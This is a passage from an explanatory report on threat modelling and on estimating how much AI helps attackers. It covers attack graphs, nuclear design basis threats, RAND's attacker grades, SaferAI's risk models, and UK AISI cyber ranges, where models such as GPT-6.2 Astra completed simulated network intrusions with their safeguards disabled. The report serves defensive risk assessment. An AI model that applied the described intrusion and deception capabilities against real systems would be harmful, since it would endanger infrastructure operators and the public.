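A tool called the attack navigator then searches the map for routes to the attacker's goal. Besides the map, it needs a profile of the attacker, data on technical weaknesses and estimates of how likely people are to fall for deception. According to the TREsPASS project's brochure, the tool is meant to list the most pressing attack opportunities and the most effective countermeasures. A related dissertation, *Modelling Socio-Technical Aspects of Organisational Security*, shows how to generate attack trees automatically from such a map.

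The Maroochy attack makes a simple example in retrospect:

| Component | In the Maroochy case |
|---|---|
| Actors | Boden; the council's operators |
| Objects | A laptop, a radio and one of the contractor's small computers |
| Data | Boden's knowledge of the system |
| Locations | The pumping stations, the central computer and the roads around them |
| Paths | The roads, and the radio links between the stations and the central computer |
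| Policy | Equipment acted on messages that seemed to come from a pumping station |

The route to the overflow runs from Boden on a public road, over a radio link, to the pumps. In an attack tree, this route has an AND node, because he needed all of the following: the knowledge, the equipment and a position within radio range. When Boden resigned, he lost his official role but still had the knowledge and equipment he needed. A list of the council's software flaws would not have shown this, but the graph has a separate node for each thing he still had.

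The graph also shows where AI could have contributed. AI might have given an attacker who had never worked on the system some of the knowledge otherwise gained from two years of installing it. That attacker would still have needed the equipment and a car. However, the graph is easy to draw after the attack. In 1999, a modeller who thought of the radio network as the council's private property might never have connected it to the road.

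AI can change an attack graph in two ways. It can make an existing step more likely to work, as when a cloned voice helps persuade a help desk to reset a password. It can also add a new path, as when a model discovers an unknown software flaw. A new path could matter more, because it may let the attacker avoid a locked door or a suspicious employee.

Lehominova, Zaporozhchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Method for Assessing the Risk of User Compromise*, use a graph of this type to study deception that spreads between colleagues. They calculate each person's risk from four probabilities:

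P(compromise) = P(delivery) × P(interaction) × (1 − P(detection)) × (1 − P(blocking))

For a malicious message to work, it must reach a person who fails to recognise the threat and acts on it, and the technical defences must fail to stop it. More persuasive AI writing would mainly make the person more likely to act and less likely to recognise the threat. The threat model then follows the connections between people who work together or share files.

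In simulations, well-protected people could still be at risk because of whom they worked with. In an invented example, a direct message deceives a finance director 1% of the time. The same attacker can take over the account of the director's assistant 20% of the time, and a message from that account deceives the director 30% of the time. The indirect route therefore works in 6% of attempts, six times as often as the direct one, so testing only the director would miss most of the risk.

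### The attackers a nuclear site must withstand

Nuclear security planners start with the attacker. A design basis threat describes the attackers that a particular site has to be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and inside help. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how governments should write one. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

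Officials begin with intelligence, police information and reports of past incidents. They set aside attackers who cannot cause serious harm and, more cautiously, those who seem to have no motive. They group the rest into types, then adjust the description of each type for cost, uncertainty and the particular site.

Two of the IAEA's rules would be useful in other industries. Officials should not dismiss an attacker because the site's existing security would stop them, since the operator might later remove it. They also should not combine the worst features of several groups unless one real group could plausibly have them all.

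The IAEA's model form for describing threats includes insiders, classifying them as active or passive and as violent or non-violent. Its guidance says outsiders may exploit them through collusion, coercion or deception. Officials must also consider a blended attack, in which a cyberattack accompanies a physical one. The IAEA's example is an armed intrusion using electronically falsified access credentials. The agency considers a cyberattack alone very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, but warns that one could weaken the measures meant to detect, delay or respond to a thief.

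The operator turns this description into attack scenarios, each with a route, the time needed to pass each barrier and the chance of detection along the way. Security planners can then compare how long the intruders still need after the first alarm with how long the guards need to arrive.

Suppose intruders need 12 minutes to reach their target, an alarm goes off two minutes in, and the guards take eight minutes to respond. The guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If a cyberattack silences that alarm and the next one goes off five minutes in, the three-minute delay makes the guards arrive a minute too late, even though neither they nor the intruders have changed pace.

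AI help with one step of an attack can change this analysis in two places. It might give computer skills to a group that officials had left out of the design basis threat for lacking them. In the scenarios, it might lower the chance of detection or shorten the delay attackers face. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12–18 months, which is slow compared with recent progress in AI, but it also wants a quicker way to share news of sudden changes.

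AI may also make it less clear who is responsible for defending against an attacker. The operator has to defend against attackers up to the level of ability set in the government's design basis threat, and the state takes the main responsibility for anyone stronger. If AI lifts a criminal gang above that level, the government must either raise the level, which costs the operator money, or deal with the gang itself. Governments should keep their design basis threats confidential, so outsiders usually can't check how they have handled this.

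### Working back from the damage

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method that starts with the damage an attack could cause. CCE assumes, in the laboratory's words, that a network targeted by a skilled and determined attacker "can and will be penetrated". *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) also assumes the attacker has passwords, physical access, engineering expertise and the right equipment.

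In the first phase, a team of engineers and security specialists lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work, and drops those that no cyberattack could cause. They rate each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria and multiply each rating by a weight. In an example for electricity companies, the weight is 3 for the area affected, the length of the outage and the number of systems involved, 2 for safety and for confidence in the repaired system, and 1 for cost.

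Freeman and colleagues apply this to a real accident. A new power plant lost electricity and therefore its control system, so the pumps that should have kept a steam turbine lubricated did not start. The damage cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. The event scored 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54%. An organisation can change the weights, and some would surely give safety more weight than the length of an outage.

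The score doesn't include how likely an attack is, so an AI model that made break-ins ten times easier wouldn't change the ranking. The method is therefore useful for deciding what to protect when nobody can predict what attackers will be able to do next year, but it can't measure how much AI has raised the risk.

AI becomes relevant in the next two phases. The team first collects the information an attacker would need about each high-ranking event. Much of it may be outside the company's control, with suppliers or in public documents. Even a job advertisement asking for experience with one manufacturer's controllers suggests which equipment the company uses. AI might help an attacker assemble many such details more quickly. The team then works out how an attacker could cause each event, including how people might take part, knowingly or unknowingly.

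In the fourth phase, the company looks for engineering changes that make it impossible to cause the damage by cyber means. If overfilling a tank would be disastrous, the company can install a separate float switch that physically cuts power to the pump when the liquid gets too high. The switch works just as well whether the attacker used AI, a stolen password or a deceived employee to reach the controls. But Freeman and colleagues claim only that an attacker can't cause the overflow "by cyber means alone". An insider standing beside the tank could disable the switch, so in a blended attack the protection also depends on who can reach the switch.

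### RAND's routes and grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. The list includes exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee and breaking into a building. RAND considered using ATT&CK's structure but chose simpler categories that readers outside cybersecurity could follow.

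It also grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each grade has an approximate upper limit, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce in full:

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
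| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal groups, even though insiders usually have far less money and expertise, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

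RAND interviewed 32 experts and used expert feedback to score each route's feasibility for each grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three grades but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could give those routes less attention. Opinions varied little on the conventional digital routes but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The scores are therefore least certain for several steps that an attacker using AI would still need people or equipment to complete.

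Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the list to 44 routes for stealing research ideas. Their experts worried most about the human routes and thought social engineering was feasible even for OC1 attackers. This is partly because someone can give away an idea in conversation, so the ranking may not apply to stealing model weights or attacking machinery.

RAND's grades fit AI-assisted attackers badly, because each grade includes all the abilities of those below it. An amateur with a strong AI model might write software like an OC3 group but have the money, staff and physical reach of OC1. An OC3 grade would overstate the danger of a physical break-in, while an OC1 grade would understate the danger to the network. Grading the digital, human and physical links separately, once with AI and once without it, would be more accurate. RAND encourages readers to adapt its categories to the attackers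 they face.

Each score also covers a single route, whereas real attackers usually combine several. RAND acknowledges that the scores therefore leave out the ability to combine routes creatively. That ability distinguished the AI-run espionage campaign described by Guru and colleagues.

### Objections to larger threat models

Adding people and places can make a model too large to use. RAND's 38 routes alone could form almost 1.8 million sequences of four, although most would make no sense. According to the dissertation on socio-technical models, combining different kinds of weakness complicates automatic analysis. The models also take skill to build, and some TREsPASS researchers experimented with physical modelling pieces so that non-technical staff could help.

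Freeman and colleagues reply that defenders don't need to map every route. They compare attacks to a tree whose branches join at the trunk, and advise teams to look for these choke points and concentrate on the most plausible scenarios. This is sensible, but AI may make an implausible scenario plausible. A team that discards a route because it would take an expert six months should write down that reason, so that someone can recheck it when better AI models appear.

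A second objection is that too little data exists on insiders to put numbers in the model. Few organisations publish such cases, and nobody can run a realistic experiment in which employees face blackmail. Numerical models of AI risk have the same difficulty. Lehominova and colleagues answer that their method can use surveys, audits and expert judgement instead of large datasets. Those sources make it possible to calculate a result without showing whether it is right. They tested the method on simulated attacks.

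Some decisions don't depend on knowing how likely an employee is to accept a bribe. A rule that two people must approve a dangerous change makes a single bribe less useful, whether one employee in 100 or one in 10,000 would take it. CCE goes furthest in avoiding such estimates by assuming that the attacker already has access. The likelihood matters more when a company has to choose between spending on staff vetting and on network monitoring, and expert guesses may be all it has to go on.

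Another criticism is that any list of scenarios will omit some. The IAEA warns that security designed only for known threats may fail against future ones, and tells officials to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. Freeman and colleagues say their scenarios are "not all-inclusive". TREsPASS hoped that automatic searches would find attacks that people could not imagine. But a search can only use what is on the map, and Probst (2015) notes in *From System Models to Attack Models* that success still depends on the modeller's experience and imagination.

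Starting from the damage helps with this problem because the float switch also stops digital attacks that nobody thought of, but the team still has to think of each kind of damage. Engineers who listed only explosions, spills and blackouts would have missed Fast16, which seems to have worked by making calculations slightly wrong.

A detailed threat model can help an attacker. Freeman and colleagues warn that the documents collected for CCE could give an outsider an insider's knowledge of the most important systems. They still consider it more dangerous not to collect them, and recommend restricting each document to people who need it. These restrictions matter more now that an intruder can use AI to read stolen files, since a finished threat model would save the attacker much of the work of understanding the plant.

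## What have stage-by-stage estimates of AI's contribution found?

Two groups have published detailed attempts to estimate how much AI helps with each step of an attack in a threat model. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated what each stage costs an attacker and tested an AI model on the expensive stages. The non-profit SaferAI and its co-authors estimated how likely each step is to succeed, with and without AI, and combined the results into an estimate of annual damage.

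### What each stage costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could drastically lower their cost. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, so mostly well-funded groups have been able to afford it. If AI does part of that work, more attackers can. The DeepMind researchers want to track the cost of a set of typical attacks as AI improves, which they compare to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

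The researchers chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting unknown software flaws, and two ways of attacking websites. They drew on Google's threat intelligence team's records of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and on records of other attacks. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

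Ten Google security experts then estimated the cost of 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. Each expert imagined a Google colleague of average skill repeating an attack without AI, and estimated the days of work and other expenses at each stage of the Lockheed Martin chain. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the work at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

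| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

By these figures, an AI that wrote perfect phishing emails would save an attacker little. Making the whole delivery stage free would cut the total cost of an attack by 8% on average. Halving the cost of reconnaissance would save slightly more.

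The figures fit cyber-physical attacks less well. The seven stages describe an intrusion into an office network, so they include no separate stage for the months that attackers spend learning and rehearsing an industrial process. Days of a security expert's time are also a poor measure of what it takes to recruit an engineer who can enter Natanz.

Cost also leaves out the chance of failure. A bribe might be cheap to offer but fail nine times out of ten. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's account of its own method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues therefore put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost. They think likelihood can identify bottlenecks just as well and may suit a wider range of dangers.

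Rodriguez and colleagues then gave the model Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks they had found. It solved 11, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and writing malware (30%), and worst at exploiting software flaws (6%). It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on a plan that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, but that result is out of date because much stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also found that evaluators were concentrating on software flaws and neglecting reconnaissance and ways of avoiding detection, and this broader finding may have held up better.

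The attempts recorded in Google's data included using AI for deception, such as researching a target's staff, writing more persuasive messages and inventing company profiles. The tests did not measure deception. A challenge counted as solved only if the model found a hidden piece of text in a computer system, which did not require getting anyone to believe a message or let somebody in.

### Nine complete attacks

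Murray and colleagues started from DeepMind's seven types but objected that they don't capture a whole attack, since phishing, for instance, is only one step. Breaking into a website is also only one step, because the harm depends on what the intruder does next. The researchers therefore combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, using RAND's grades for the attackers.

| Grade | Attack | Main method of entry |
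|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Diverting a company's invoice payments | Phishing |
| OC2 | Stealing data for extortion | Bought passwords |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Phishing |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | No entry needed |
| OC3 | Ransomware at a small company | Software flaw |
| OC3 | Ransomware at a large company | Software flaw |
| OC4 | Blackout at a mid-sized electricity company | Software flaw |
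| OC4 | Blackout at a very large electricity company | Software flaw |
| OC5 | Espionage at a defence contractor | Malware that rewrites itself |

They kept scenarios that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Because the last criterion favours attacks that AI could help with, it is unsurprising to find that AI helps in most of them. The preference for common attacks will also tend to exclude one that combines a bribed employee with a planted device.

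For each scenario, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In the small-company ransomware model, for example, Murray and colleagues assume that 700 groups carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They suppose that about 200 of these groups are the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of the groups still left get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, each making perhaps 200 attempts a year.

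The plausible range is 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. Ransomware is one of the better-documented crimes, and comparable figures for power company employees who take bribes would be much harder to find.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers took the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK's office matrix and kept those where failure would end the attack. They estimated that, without AI, a ransomware group gets into a small company in 60% of attempts, then runs its code in 50% of cases, gains higher privileges in 70%, spreads to other machines in 65% and deploys the ransomware in 80%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 11%, or roughly 220 successes from 2,000 attempts.

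Some tactics involve several methods. For these, the models use an AND rule if the attacker needs every method, an OR rule if one is enough and the attacker can try them all, and a CHOICE rule if one is enough but the attacker can try only one.

### From test scores to chances of success

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers first had to measure how good it is. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, or standard tests, and chose two. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

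The estimates cover three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that today's are probably closer to the third level than to the second.

Placing a real AI on this scale requires a rough approximation. The best system with published BountyBench results had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three harder tasks.

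Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. The study used a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each expert had to judge ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a low and a high figure, and a level of confidence for each of the 50 combinations. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's later article, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

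That was too slow and expensive to repeat eight times. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Each run used only one expert's answers because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to do well. Many runs gave a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

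Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the eight simulated scenarios may badly understate the risk.

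### Where the models found uplift

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware at large companies and espionage. The simulated experts' rationale for the decreases was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues think the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty also contributed.

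The models calculate the average of an uncertain quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 0 to 80 attacks a year, with 10 the most likely and an average of 20. If a simulated expert still considers 10 the most likely figure with AI but gives a range of only 5 to 15, the average halves to 10. The simulated experts did give overly narrow ranges in some scenarios, so part of the apparent fall in risk is probably an artefact of those ranges. Narrow ranges could also have hidden some uplift elsewhere.

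None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues divided the credit according to the logarithm of each factor's increase, which suits factors that are multiplied together. If AI doubled the chance of success and quadrupled the number of attackers, the first would get a third of the credit and the second two-thirds. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure, which AI doesn't supply.

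AI seemed to help most with getting in (Initial Access), running malicious code (Execution) and causing the final disruption (Impact). The detailed results also include gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. The pattern varied widely, and in some scenarios the chance of getting in fell. Most scenarios also involve entry through a software flaw or with bought passwords, so a high score for Initial Access is weak evidence about AI's contribution to deception.

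For small-company ransomware, where human experts made the estimates, the largest obstacles changed as the AI improved. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* measures each step's importance as an obstacle by its share of the total "surprisal" of all steps, where a step's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its chance of success. In the four-stage example with chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, stage A accounts for 40% of the total and B for 28%. If AI raises A's chance to 0.4, A's share falls to 21% and B becomes the largest obstacle, at 36%, although B is no harder than before. In SaferAI's results, getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle both without AI and with the AI of late 2025. It mattered less at the top level of AI, where the steps inside the network became comparatively harder.

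Uncertainty grew with the AI's ability. The human experts considered a few very bad outcomes possible, and these raised the average damage above the damage in at least three-quarters of the simulations. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The two blackout scenarios

The two infrastructure scenarios come closest to a cyber-physical attack. In both, a leading state hacking group enters an electricity company's office network through an unknown software flaw, crosses to the control network and cuts the power. In one, tens of thousands of the company's roughly 500,000 customers lose power for hours or days. In the other, about a million of the company's seven to nine million customers lose power.

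The estimated risk rose in both scenarios, but the two main measures changed differently for large and small companies. As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks increased less against large companies. Murray and colleagues see a possible sign that AI draws attackers to bigger targets, but they call for more direct modelling. The evidence for this is weak because no panel of human experts estimated AI's effect in either scenario. It is also unclear where many extra attackers would come from, since the scenarios concern leading state groups. AI would have to raise weaker groups to that level or lead existing ones to become more aggressive.

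In explaining their estimate for the large company, the simulated experts said that the AI of late 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits (ways of using software flaws), but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. Much of the projected increase therefore depends on one digital skill. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 apparently got in by email without needing a software flaw, then spent months learning to operate three control systems. A model that doubled the chance of finding a flaw might have done little to shorten that work, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it directly.

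The 14 tactics in the models also add to the problem because they come from ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, which lacks the industrial matrix's separate tactics for blocking safety functions and manipulating a physical process. An estimator has to fit understanding a substation into a general category such as Discovery or Impact. Rehearsing on similar equipment would probably come under Resource Development, which the researchers sometimes assume always succeeds. When they do, they count a failure to prepare as fewer attempts, and better preparation as a higher chance of success at later steps. The arithmetic can still work, but nobody directly estimates how much AI helps an attacker rehearse.

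The models also leave out amateurs who attack infrastructure. Murray and colleagues excluded them as unrealistic, and acknowledge that their method works poorly for attacks that don't yet happen, because someone has to guess an absolute number of attackers instead of a multiple of the current number. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility had no demonstrated expertise in control systems, which suggests that this gap matters, although that attempt failed.

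### Deception, insiders and devices

None of the nine scenarios includes a recruited insider or a planted device. People appear mainly as phishing victims, and even the estimates of AI's help with phishing come from hacking tests. Murray and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they had to assume that an AI's progress on hacking puzzles gives some indication of its progress at deceiving people.

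That assumption is most doubtful for the amateur who diverts invoice payments, the scenario in which the AI of late 2025 raised risk the most. The simulated experts attributed the rise to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about the recipients. Cybench and BountyBench measure neither ability, so the simulated experts must have relied on what Claude already knew about phishing. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how the risk changes when a model's benchmark score rises.

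Field trials would be better evidence for this step. In the German university trial, AI tailoring raised the click rate by between a half and almost threefold, depending on the comparison. A risk model could use that range directly, with a separate estimate of how often a click gives the attacker access. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled comparisons of attacks with and without AI would be ideal, but object that such studies are expensive, sometimes impossible, and can't measure models that don't exist yet.

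The human experts also pointed to obstacles that no hacking test would measure. Some thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is being accepted, and mentioned one gang that had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit. They disagreed strongly about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. The experts noted that an attacker might move between machines by exploiting a flaw or deceiving an employee, and that a weaker AI could help with the deception. Their estimates for that step varied widely, perhaps partly because a single number had to cover both methods.

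SaferAI's method could include an insider by treating recruitment as an extra required step, or as an alternative to breaking in, and estimating it with and without AI. The estimates would be rough, but analysts could still use the model to see when they matter. Suppose an attacker can try both a software break-in, which works 10% of the time, and an insider, who provides a way in either 1% or 10% of the time. The overall chance of getting in is then 11% or 19%. At a well-defended site where the software route works only 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 1% or 10%. The guess about insiders changes the result ninefold there, so a model that omits them is most misleading for the best-defended targets.

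A planted device would also need separate estimates for getting it into the building and keeping it from being noticed. AI might help design the device or a cover story for the person carrying it. A single figure for Initial Access would mix those effects.

### Doubts about the experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran two SaferAI studies with other AI models as the experts. (Fritz had also worked on the SaferAI report.) The earlier study had asked two panels of human experts how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated by GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by only 5 points. Agreement with a human panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because another human panel might have disagreed.

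In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the human experts well on probabilities and less well on quantities. The direction of the error depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower figures than the human experts for SaferAI, but Claude Opus 4.1 expected a larger increase in attackers and attempts than the experts did. By the end, giving the same model a different professional role changed the answers by only about half a percentage point, while switching models changed them by more than four points, so five roles played by one model are much less varied than five people.

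Lorenz and Fritz also found that one question was ambiguous. The experts' briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. The question asked about the size of a payment that had been made, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When they reworded the question, the gap largely disappeared. A human panel might have misread the question just as easily, but correcting the mistake would have meant calling everyone back.

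Simulated experts can be tested on questions with known answers. When asked to predict how well AI systems had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average. That is impressive, but the models had the scores of similar systems to work from, and predicting a benchmark score differs from predicting whether a state agency can black out a city.

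In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien made a more basic criticism, arguing for showing experts a new AI model and asking how much annual damage it would cause, instead of having them estimate each step. An expert who estimates the total can allow for reactions that SaferAI's risk models leave out, such as more criminals attempting attacks as they become more profitable, or companies spending more on defence as losses grow. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same. Fabien also warned that experts may agree on each narrow step yet disagree about the total, in which case the risk model would not show their disagreement.

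*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones leave each expert imagining a different attack. It concedes that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, since a single figure for attacks per attacker doesn't capture how behaviour might change after the first attack of a given kind. It favours using both approaches and comparing the results.

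For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters directly estimated the biological risk from increasingly capable AI models. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified abilities. That fivefold increase doesn't show which step AI makes easier. A similar estimate for blackouts could help a government decide how worried to be, but an electricity company choosing between staff vetting and network monitoring would need to know where the increase came from.

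SaferAI had not yet checked its models against real incidents when it published the article. Murray and colleagues consider the ability to make such checks one of the main advantages of using numbers. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and actual losses don't change, its makers know they have to revise it. That could work for ransomware, which causes measurable losses every year, but blackouts caused by hackers are so rare that a badly wrong estimate could go uncorrected for decades.

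## What do capability evaluations test, and how could they cover people and physical access?

SaferAI estimated AI's contribution to an attack from two collections of separate hacking tasks. Evaluators have since built tests in which a model must carry an intrusion from one computer to the next, and the newest models complete some of these tests on every attempt. The new tests cover far more of a digital attack than the separate tasks did, but they leave out people and buildings.

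### From single puzzles to whole intrusions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved to "capture the flag" challenges, where a model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

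A real intruder has to connect dozens of such steps across several machines. AISI tests this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

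The range also records partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps as divided into nine milestones. Partial scores matter a lot for mixed attacks, because a model that always stalls at the same step fails the test but may still give a gang all the help it needs if one of its members can do that step.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure didn't show how well it could handle industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts,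 a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly score three out of ten.

Both ranges start with the intruder already inside the network. They have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also built a vulnerable path into each range for the model to find.

Zero Energy, which AISI unveiled on 1 December 2026, has no planted attack path. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

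*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and used a median of $168 of computing. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

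The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the developers' safeguards against hacking were off, so a member of the public would not get the same results. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the network differed from a real company's: it was small, used no cloud services, had one Windows security feature turned off, and ran software without the latest updates.

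AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that let the models reach protected internal systems directly. They were supposed to start outside and break in through the outward-facing computers. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once they have some internal access, but weaker evidence about whether they could have got in.

### What single-step scores predict

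AISI's results can be used to check whether scores on separate tasks predict success at a whole sequence. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges in April. It finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 30% of attempts. If each step had been as hard as those challenges, and the steps had been independent, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. The same calculation with the nine milestones instead of the 32 steps predicts success in about 6% of attempts.

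The calculation is wrong partly because most steps in an intrusion are presumably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and partly because a model that fails at a step can usually try again. The forecast also depends heavily on the size of each link, since the same score gives almost zero if the analyst counts steps and 6% if they count milestones.

By May, the forecasts were too high instead of too low. AISI's set of separate tasks included six that would take an expert more than eight hours each, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Multiplying those success rates gives a forecast of 100% for the range The Last Ones, but the model failed it in four of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on the six long tasks and failed the range in seven of ten attempts.

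On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra got opposite results. One failed every time, and the other succeeded in every completed run. This gap would have been hard to predict from their scores on separate network-attack tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives average success rates of 94% and 100% on those tasks. AISI says the models that succeeded on Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Standard tasks may not require any of this.

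*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to assemble a much larger collection, with 1,148 small ranges covering 287 different attack chains. In each range, the attacker has to compromise three machines in a row. Among runs that got past the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to finish, depending on the attacking system and the conditions. If the two remaining machines were equally hard, the attacker compromised each of them roughly 73% to 87% of the time.

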